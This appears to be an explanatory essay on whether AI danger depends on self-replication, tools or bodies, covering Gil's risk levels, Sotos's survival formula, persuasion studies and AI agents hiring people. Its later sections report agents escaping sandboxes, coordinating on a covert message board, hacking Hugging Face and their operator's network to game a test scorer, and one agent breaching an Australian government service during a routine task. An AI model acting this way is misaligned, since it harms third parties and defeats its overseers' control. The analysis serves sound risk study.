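# Does an AI's danger to humanity depend on whether it can reproduce or get hold of tools?

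## What does the argument claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think this fear is misplaced. The two sides disagree about how intelligent machines will become, what goals they would pursue, and what even a very intelligent program could physically do to eight billion people. A common answer to the last question is that an AI that cannot copy itself and has nothing to operate can do only limited damage, while one with a human-like body, able to use everything people have built, might threaten the whole species.

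The systems in question consist of a model and whatever surrounds it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can copy and run these open-weight models. On its own, a model only produces output, mostly text or code. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. To build one, developers add software that executes what the model proposes, feeds back the results and lets it continue. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that autonomy, memory and access to resources belong to the whole system, so nobody can infer them from the model alone. Two identical models can therefore pose quite different risks if the systems around them differ.

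### Gil's two levels

The technology investor Elad Gil sorted the dangers of AI into two levels in his essay *AI Safety* (31 March 2023). This is an early and very simple threat gradation, a scale that ranks AI systems by how dangerous their abilities or access make them.

On the lower level, technology risk, AI is like fire, cars or nuclear reactors in that people can abuse it and it can go wrong. Gil lists six harms at this level. An AI could sway an election with false information. It could kill people, by accident or on a user's instructions, for instance by shutting down a hospital or misdirecting a train. It could hack a power grid and turn it off. It could help design a virus that escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic. It could serve a totalitarian regime through censorship and the erasure of history. Finally, it could start to act for itself, use the web to gather money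 and power, and manipulate society at scale.

Gil grants that some of these could be large disasters, but he calls them survivable because the AI remains digital. As a last resort, he argues, people can shut down every data centre and computer in the world, accept the setback, adapt and restart. He agrees with sceptics that, in the short term, you can always unplug the data centre.

The upper level is species risk, which Gil describes as a risk that could kill all humans. He says one or two breakthroughs would lead to it. In one, AI begins to write its own successors. Gil pointed to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was then writing nearly 40% of the code in files where programmers had switched it on, and to teams working on AI that would build the next version of itself. Once such systems copy and alter themselves, he expects natural selection to favour the variants that grab the most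 computing power and energy. But he notes that even these variants act on the physical world largely through people, so if most people died, the AI would not survive either.

The other breakthrough is robotics. Gil expects there to be strong economic reasons to let AI-controlled machines build houses, data centres and power plants and to use them in defence, until robots can build the factories that make more robots. After that, turning off the data centre would be harder because the AI could fight to defend it. People and machines would have to bargain over who gets a lithium mine, or whether land goes to cities or to more data centres. Gil describes giving AI a physical form as a one-way door. He lists a ban on advanced robotics as a possible countermeasure, but sees strong economic forces against it.

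The essay is inconsistent about whether the danger requires both breakthroughs. Gil says that robotics "may be sufficient" when he introduces them, but his summary requires self-replication, self-evolution and robots together. If robots are enough, the argument doesn't need reproduction, and a fleet of machines under one unchanging model could already threaten the species. If both breakthroughs are needed, the same fleet stays on the lower level.

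Some critics reject the upper level outright. In an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and they fault both utopians and doomsayers for a tendency to "treat it akin to a separate species". They disagree with Gil about what AI will become, but one can accept or reject the narrower argument examined here without settling that disagreement.

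### The argument in premises

Gil does not set his reasoning out formally. A reconstruction that is fair to him, and somewhat stricter, runs like this:

1. Extinction requires physical effects on a planetary scale.
2. An AI system gets such effects only through its own tools, its own bodies or its own numbers.
3. People can switch off a system that lacks these.
4. So the danger from such a system is limited: it may cause a disaster, but humanity survives.

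The first premise is well supported. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, looked for a way AI could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive one, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Nuclear war fit the hypothesis, since some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out engineered pandemics or the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases, but it judged both immensely hard to carry out and neither possible by accident. These are three people's judgements about scenarios,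 with no experiment behind them. Still, like the premise, they leave anyone who predicts extinction to explain what would kill the last survivors.

The other two premises contain separate reassurances. The first, incapacity, is that the system has nothing to do damage with. The second, stoppability, is that people can turn the system off whatever it has. If the first were secure, nobody would need the second. Gil's essay relies mostly on stoppability, because the AI on his lower level already breaks into power grids and holds money. It stays on that level because it runs on computers that people can reach.

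Even if a system without equipment is safe, a system with equipment is not necessarily deadly. Vermeer concludes that an AI's attempt to exterminate humanity would fail if the AI lacked any one of four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it is doing, and the ability to carry on without people. Bodies and factories are relevant to the second and fourth, but they do not supply the objective. Gil argues that selection among copies would supply it, which is one reason his argument depends so much on what he means by reproduction.

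### Reproduction and tools

"Reproduction" can mean three different processes, which Gil doesn't distinguish. The simplest is copying software, which means starting another instance of the same weights on another computer. Companies do this routinely to serve more customers. Self-copying is the special case in which an AI system starts a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. The second process, evolution by selection, also requires that the copies differ and that the differences affect which of them spread, so a million exact copies of one set of weights are not evolving. The third, physical self-reproduction, is machines making more machines of their own kind, including the parts and energy these need. It is measured by closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply itself. A program that copies itself onto a rented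 server has a closure of about zero, because people built the server, power it and repair it.

These processes are also relevant to different parts of the argument. Extra copies make a system harder to switch off, selection might give it goals nobody chose, and only physical self-reproduction affects how much it needs people. The claim that AI becomes dangerous once it can reproduce may therefore be true in one sense of "reproduce" and false in the other two.

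Here, a tool is an effector that a system can operate directly, such as a web browser, a bank account, a laboratory machine or a robot arm. An effector is anything through which a system changes the world outside itself, including words addressed to people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system that can describe an action in text can't necessarily perform it. Performing it takes an interface and permissions. The operator may supply these, or the system may acquire them while working, for example by earning money and renting a server. The operator can list the tools it supplied but may not know about those the system acquired.

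### What the premises leave out

The second premise tacitly assumes that people do not serve as the system's effectors. Gil's own list does not fit this assumption, because voters carry out the election harm and a laboratory releases the virus. Holden Karnofsky challenges the assumption in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, arguing that AI without a body could still be dangerous because it could recruit human allies, make money and operate machines remotely. He asks readers to picture a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about bodiless AIs. The comparison is good for the case it covers, but it applies much less well to a single chatbot, because it grants the AIs human-level skill, a common purpose and numbers on the scale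 of the world's population.

The argument also assumes that access stays fixed, since its premises classify a system by what it has now. But operators widen the role of a system that proves useful, and some deployments may let it obtain further resources on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the initial restrictions incomplete evidence of the limits that will hold later.

Shutdown also has to come in time. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard for a model running on known machines. They add that the general argument also requires that people notice the danger early enough, that it sits in components they can reach, and that stopping those components does not create an even greater hazard. Gil's pandemic does not meet these conditions. Once the virus has left the laboratory, switching off the computer that helped to design it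 does not bring it back, and switching off every computer in the world would disable hospitals and vaccine research just when people needed them most.

Gil's remark that the AI would perish along with humanity adds the assumption that the AI needs people alive. This need could deter the AI from killing everyone, or it could make the AI unable to do so. It would deter only a system whose plans take its own survival into account, not a reckless system or a person who wants mass death and uses AI to cause it. Inability is a more reliable barrier. Vermeer reasons that full extinction would take follow-up actions after society had begun to collapse, so an AI that broke down with its power supply could not finish. The Sociable, a technology news site, lists the ability "to survive and operate without human maintainers" among the conditions in the RAND study, and whether machines could ever do this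 is an engineering question.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The last hidden assumption is that extinction is the only outcome that counts. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. Irreversible collapse means that the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery does not require restoring today's institutions, and a collapse that lasts for centuries is not irreversible if recovery remains possible. Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the future, though people are still alive and may be numerous and well off. Delegating decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people have a realistic way of taking the decisions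 back.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that shows where Gil's reassurance applies. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The formula sets out the terms without assigning numbers to them, so it is not a forecast. Gil's claim that people can adapt and restart amounts to saying that Q is high, which makes the first term small. It doesn't change the second term, which covers a gradual loss of control with no sudden disaster and no moment when anybody would think of shutting down the world's computers. The last harm on Gil's lower level, an AI that gathers money and power and manipulates society, could lead to that loss of control. Gil classes this harm as survivable, which is right if the only question is whether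 people stay alive.

For this reason, it is more useful to define "species-level risk" more broadly than Gil does, as a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, as distinct from a disaster it survives. The RAND team's findings support his first premise only for extinction, because the team set out to examine nothing else.

### Six cases

Six cases, ordered from the least equipped AI to the most, make the argument specific enough to test. Distinguishing only between AIs with tools and AIs without them is too coarse.

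1. The sealed system runs on an isolated computer. It has no network connection and no tools, and nobody outside the test acts on its output.
2. The text-only adviser answers questions. Its one effector is language, and whatever happens next happens because a person read the answer and did something.
3. The agent with software tools can browse, run programs, send messages and use accounts, with whatever permissions it has been able to get. It runs on machines that its operator controls.
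4. The self-copying agent can also start working copies of itself on other computers without human help, so switching off the original may no longer end the activity.
5. The agent that runs androids controls human-shaped robots, which can work in places, and with tools, made for people. This is the strongest form of the case for bodies, because such a machine could in principle open any door and drive any truck that a person can. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The robots still come from human factories and depend on human suppliers for spare parts.
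6. The machine economy maintains and reproduces itself. It mines its materials, generates its power and makes its own chips and robots, with a closure high enough that it could go on if every human being disappeared.

A case on the list doesn't necessarily include the ones before it. For example, an agent could run a thousand androids from a single data centre without copying itself, and a self-copying agent may have no access to robots. Gil's line between the two levels falls around the fourth and fifth cases, depending on whether one considers robots sufficient. He places everything before that line, including the adviser and the agent with software tools, on the side that humanity survives.

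## Is an intelligence without tools harmless?

Of the six cases, only the sealed system is harmless by definition, because nobody acts on what it produces. The text-only adviser has no tools either, but people read its answers, so its danger depends on what those people can do and how much its answers can influence their actions.

### A mind and its peripheral systems

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (John Sotos, 2021) divides any dangerous actor into a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, and the peripheral systems it acts through, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, points out that a central system with no peripheral systems can't affect anybody's life, however clever or malevolent it is. He compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed.

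Sotos concludes that people who worry about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, are wrong to focus on intelligence. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had no intelligence. Stalin was not superintelligent, but with the Soviet security apparatus he could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos adds that Stalin could not have done so in Switzerland with the same brain.

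These examples establish that a catastrophe requires a means of carrying it out, but not a genius. The mind controlling those means may still matter, since many rulers have controlled a large police force without killing a million of their own citizens. To find out how much it matters, one would have to keep the means the same and change only who uses them.

Sotos counts words as a peripheral system. His example is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to start the American Revolution in 1776. His guarantee therefore covers only a sealed system, and anyone who cites him to show that a chatbot is safe because it only talks has misread him. Very few real machines are sealed, since a system whose output nobody uses is of little value to the people who pay to run it. The guarantee no longer applies once a developer reads the system's answer and acts on it, because the system is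 then acting as an adviser.

### How much risk one more actor adds

Most of Sotos's case does not need isolation. He assumes that a superintelligence would have peripheral systems to use, and argues that it would still add little to the danger people already pose. To measure this he takes a simple model. N actors are able to end civilisation, they act independently, and each has the same chance P of doing it in any given year. The probability that civilisation still exists after y years is then

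(1 − P)^(N × y).

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which civilisation has an even chance of reaching:

y = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

Sotos defines the end of civilisation as either extinction or a collapse in which people lose most of their technological capacity. His formula therefore also counts disasters from which humanity could recover, so its results are not estimates of extinction risk.

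In Sotos's main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to cause such a collapse, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. The median survival time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these biologists raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, which is why Sotos thinks the arrival of the first superintelligence could matter no more than the training of one more biologist.

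The inputs are guesses (Sotos himself thinks one in a million is probably too low), so the results aren't reliable forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how the risk changes when the newcomer is more or less dangerous than everyone else. When P is small, the yearly chances add up, so an actor k times as dangerous as a biologist counts as k biologists.

| Added to the 3,000 biologists | Median survival time |
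|---|---|
| Nobody | 231 years |
| One actor as dangerous as a biologist | 231 years less 28 days |
| One actor 100 times as dangerous | about 224 years |
| One actor with a 5% chance spread over 92 years | about 195 years |
| One actor with a 0.3% chance every year | about 115 years |
| One actor with a 5% chance every year | about 13 years |

The first two rows are Sotos's own results, and the others apply his formula. The 5% comes from a 2008 survey in which researchers estimated the chance that a superintelligent machine would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the other side, Sotos applies the full 5% to each year. He notes that such an AI would be equivalent to 50,000 more biologists, but he doesn't convert this into years. Doing so lowers the median from 231 years to about 13, and the AI alone accounts for about 94% of the yearly risk.

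He does make this kind of calculation for people. If the 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median time before such a plague would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% yearly chance, it would be 4.2 years. By the same reasoning, a single unusual AI could be more dangerous than thousands of biologists. The 28-day figure follows only if the AI is about as dangerous as one person, which is what the two sides disagree about.

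### Where tools and copies enter the formula

P combines the probability that an actor tries to end civilisation in a given year with the probability that the attempt succeeds. Tools raise the probability of success but do not directly affect the probability of an attempt. The sealed system has zero probability of success, so P is zero whatever its goals are. This restates Sotos's opening claim.

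Copies of an AI would each add to N if they acted independently. A thousand of them, each as dangerous as one biologist, would make N 4,000 and the median about 173 years. But copies of one model are not independent, because they run the same weights and so share the same flaws and tend to do similar things in similar circumstances. In the extreme case, either all of them make the attempt or none does, and the thousand count as a single actor. If together they could do no more than one copy could, the loss would again be 28 days. More plausibly, they would divide the work and succeed where a single copy would fail, which would raise P for that one actor. Karnofsky's population of bodiless AIs with a common purpose is an example.

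The formula also assumes that every actor stays in place with the same P every year. If operators instead run the AI with the 5% yearly chance for one year and then shut it down, civilisation faces that 5% risk only once. If it survives, the median returns to 231 years. That is the benefit of Gil's off switch in this model, and copies that the operators couldn't find would remove much of it, even if the copies made the system no more capable.

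### The reply that dangerous people come first

Sotos answers the high figure with an argument about timing. He calls software that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains a "savant"; his examples include a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. Since a superintelligence has to excel at everything, savants must exist before it does. A malevolent person with a savant can therefore get to any existing peripheral system first, including engineered microbes, which worry Sotos most. He adds that the total risk can't exceed 100%, so if people have already made it 99% likely that civilisation ends within twenty years, a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point.

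The arithmetic is correct, but it only settles who deserves the blame in a world that is almost certainly lost. The ceiling also matters only if people are extremely dangerous. If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the risk over twenty years is about 6%, and an AI could still add a great deal to it. Sotos gets nearer to the ceiling by counting the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. At the same yearly chance per person, civilisation's median survival time is 3.8 years. But if all of them had carried that chance since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% probability of lasting until 2026. Its survival is weak evidence that either far fewer people have the ability or far fewer would use it.

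Sotos's practical advice holds up better than his ranking of the risks. He recommends assuming the worst about the central system and limiting what the peripheral systems can do, as the United States has tried to do with safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches. Such limits work against both people and AIs. They also give people more time, because even a superintelligence that finished its plan in minutes might need physical things that take much longer to make, such as billions of doses of a virus. But Sotos also counts conversation as a peripheral system, and it is hard to see what a comparable safeguard for it would be.

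### Can text reach the physical world?

Some sceptics do not count words as tools. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, describes an automated system as a control centre with sensors and actuators, and a language model as a small part of the control centre. He argues that the model's uses are confined to virtual space and that it "cannot directly affect the real world". Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay reprinted in 2023, argues that AI has no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do the kind of damage that pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

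Xie's statement is true because of the word "directly", but a head of government can't directly affect very much either. Xie still thinks people might misuse AI in ways that destroy humanity, a view close to Sotos's. The other essay mentions criminals who clone voices for scams, in which the victim, not the software, usually moves the money. Its discussion of infrastructure covers only the access that AI had in 2023.

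The objection is best read as a claim about how much an AI can get people to do using only text. To cause harm on a large scale, an AI that can only give advice would have to change what people believe, get them to act on it, and get some of them to do physical work. For a deliberate attack, it would also have to keep them from refusing or raising the alarm. Researchers have good evidence on whether AI can change beliefs, some on whether it can get people to act, and a little on whether it can get them to do physical work. None of their studies tested whether an AI could recruit people for an atrocity.

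### What a conversation can change

The best evidence on belief also provides a comparison missing from Sotos's examples, between an AI and humans using the same effector. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or longer, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

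The human persuaders became steadily more skilled. The first were ordinary online workers, followed by roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Next came 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the third experiment, the researchers added professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

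| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This practice narrowed the gap but did not close it. (The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment.) No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

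Its advantage seems to come from volume. The AI sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

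With the same text box on both sides, the choice of central system made a clear difference, so in Sotos's terms the danger of a peripheral system depends on which central system uses it. But the difference disappeared at human typing speed, so the result is not evidence that the AI had found arguments humans could not. Limiting speed and message length would limit the effector, which is the kind of measure Sotos recommends.

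The fourth experiment measured donations, since changing people's opinions may not change what they do. It compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%.

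Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policies, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect of the charity conversations on a new donation four and a half months later. This should reassure anyone who fears that one chat will permanently convert a population. It is less reassuring about single acts, because the charity kept the money from the first round regardless of how people felt in September.

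### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, each assigned one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Each participant talked to an AI, which tried to persuade those in the treatment group to sign. A signature counted only if the participant went to another website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

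The team found no significant correlation between how much conversations changed people's opinions and how many signatures they produced. Packing a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. This evidence suggests that an AI in need of helpers would do better to look for people who partly agree with it than to try to convert its opponents. It would find many such people if its goal were nuclear disarmament, but very few if its goal were to end humanity.

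Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to sit through the conversation, so they gave it more attention than most strangers on the internet would. The acts, a signature or a few pence for a children's charity, took little effort or money, and most people consider them harmless or good. The results refute the claim that text can't lead people to act. It is unknown how far the effect would extend to acts that are frightening, illegal or require a large sacrifice.

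### People who work for an AI

An AI can also get people to act for it by paying them, which requires less persuasion. The best-documented AI employer is Luna, an agent that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, the company gave it a three-year lease, a credit card and a $100,000 budget. The company says Luna had a job description written and advertised within five minutes. It then interviewed applicants by phone and hired two. Some applicants reportedly did not realise they were talking to an AI. Luna also found contractors to paint the shop, though at one point it selected Afghanistan as the location for the job.

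Luna had a good deal of human help. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and Fortune (2026) notes that the two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna directs physical work, but with a company's money, legal identity and supervision. It is an agent with software tools, since it has a credit card and accounts, but the hiring itself consisted of words and the promise of wages.

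RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, involves less supervision and is harder to interpret. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. In its own description on the website of Y Combinator, which backs young companies, RentAHuman says that it now supports live deployments in which agents hire and coordinate workers, including an AI-managed laundromat.

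AI agents can hire people through the site RentAHuman, but its records show little completed work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through a programming interface, which is meant for software but which a person can also use. The median offer was $25 per worker. The site marked only 37 listings as completed, and for 35 of those it recorded no worker. A reporter who tried the site that month earned nothing in two days (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026).

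By 31 May the site had more tasks, but it was still unclear who had posted them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required physical action. The sites' own data attributed 72 listings to an agent or bot, under only 20 different names, but nobody had verified these labels. More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled.

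It is much clearer that people will take these jobs than how many of the employers are AIs. The 303 listings in February drew 50,953 applications. The site's data labelled the poster as human in 300 of them, including every listing posted by software, so applicants had little way of knowing whom they would be working for. Semafor's writer hoped that no listing asked anyone to synthesise viral DNA. An open request like that would probably alarm someone, but a worker who sees only one innocuous step of a larger plan has little reason to suspect harm.

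### What the lack of a body still prevents

Lacking a body doesn't stop an AI from acting, because it can get people to act for it. But people have drawbacks that a body of its own wouldn't. They are slow, they cost money, and they can refuse or call the police. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan needs twenty helpers and that each has a 90% chance of finishing the job without raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty do so is about 12%. An AI could replace helpers who merely refuse, but it couldn't undo an alarm. This is why Vermeer's conditions for extinction include both winning people's help and hiding the purpose, and why getting people to run small paid errands is poor evidence that an AI could meet those conditions.

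An AI that can act only through people would also lose them if everyone died, so its words alone could cause extinction only if they led people to release something that keeps killing without further help. Whether that is feasible depends on weapons and biology, and a more persuasive AI would not change it.

Permanent disempowerment is different because it leaves the helpers alive. People who came to rely on AI advice for political and economic decisions could gradually hand over control, even if no machine ever acted on the physical world. None of the experiments comes close to demonstrating this, and their effects faded, which makes it less likely that a single conversation would be decisive. But people often consult advisers many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned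 AI, one whose objectives conflict with those of the people in charge, could influence the people who audit it. If it succeeded, it might persuade people to leave it running or to give it the tools it was supposed to lack.

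## How do AI systems get tools, and can they get more than they are given?

The people who run an AI give it tools to make it more useful, so it rarely has to persuade anyone to provide them. Since the summer of 2026 there has also been detailed evidence of agents extending their own access without their operators' knowledge.

### How a text model comes to act

A developer turns a language model into an agent by adding to its input a description of the available tools and how to request each one. If a user asks when the last train leaves, the model writes a request for a web search in a fixed format. Surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, detects the request, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another request or a final answer. A long task may take thousands of these cycles.

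The model only requests actions. The harness carries them out, and it can block a request, require a person's approval or run the action on a restricted machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in much of the company's training and testing, isolated virtual computers called sandboxes execute the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation. The sandboxes limit which programs the model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside them.

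An agent may be able to do more than its list of tools suggests. A timetable search does one thing, but a command line lets the agent run programs it has written itself, which can do whatever the machine's permissions allow. An agent that is allowed to use an internet-connected service also has a potential path to the internet, even if nobody intended one. Granted access is what the operator meant the agent to have, and acquired access is everything else it gets control of, whether by breaking through a security barrier or by using access that someone left open by mistake.

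### Access as a decision

Because the tools belong to the harness, an operator can add or remove them in a day without changing the model. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with filters that block dangerous uses, but testers have run the same model with the filters off and with internet access. OpenAI also tested how prone a model was to break into infrastructure while it worked on hacking exercises. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A danger rating that doesn't specify the model's setup could be wrong by that factor.

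Operators are also starting to connect agents to physical equipment. Anthropic has opened a research preview of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers as the first users. An agent in such a laboratory would be able to act on the physical world without anything like a human body.

Companies that develop AI agents already run very large numbers of them internally. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in one set of experiments in July 2026. That same month, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. These figures cover testing, not commercial use, but even a very rare kind of misbehaviour will turn up somewhere among so many runs.

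### The Hugging Face incident

The July experiments used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with one another, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They used security flaws in this service to reach the internet and set up a message board.

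Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

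The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the exercises. Over the following days, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and became administrators of a research cluster.

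The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes by illegitimate means, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the models' written reasoning, conclude that the agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got the codes, so the attack could not have improved their results.

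Although the motive was narrow, OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began to collect credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own exercise to find something out for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although some agents that came across the board called the activity unethical and left.

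Communication made the agents much more capable than they would have been separately. Suppose that each of n agents independently has a probability p of getting past a barrier, and that any agent that succeeds tells the others how. The chance that the whole group gets past is then the chance that at least one agent succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is about 86%. These numbers are invented, and the real advantage of having many agents is smaller because copies of one model tend to try similar things. But the pattern fits what Wijk and colleagues describe. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to build on one agent's discovery, which a test of a single isolated agent would have missed.

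The attack ended partly because many runs had finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and partly because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant.

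OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim comes from a retrospective test on a known incident, and unfamiliar incidents are harder to catch.

### A routine request for statistics

The agent in that incident had been told to hack, but a case from June 2026 suggests that agents may also do so during ordinary work. An OpenAI agent was supposed to find published figures on how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the normal route failed, it used a vulnerability in the statistics service of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, to access internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian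 government* reports that the agent did not reach individual patient records.

Nobody noticed this agent's breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing past activity (TechRadar gives the discovery date as July in one place and mid-August in another) and emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed it might never have come to light without the email.

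The agent had been given a harmless goal and, as far as anyone has reported, never sought more access than that goal seemed to call for. But a harmless goal can lead to harmful kinds of access, and this one led the agent into a government system. The company has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it not public, within at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

### A door left open

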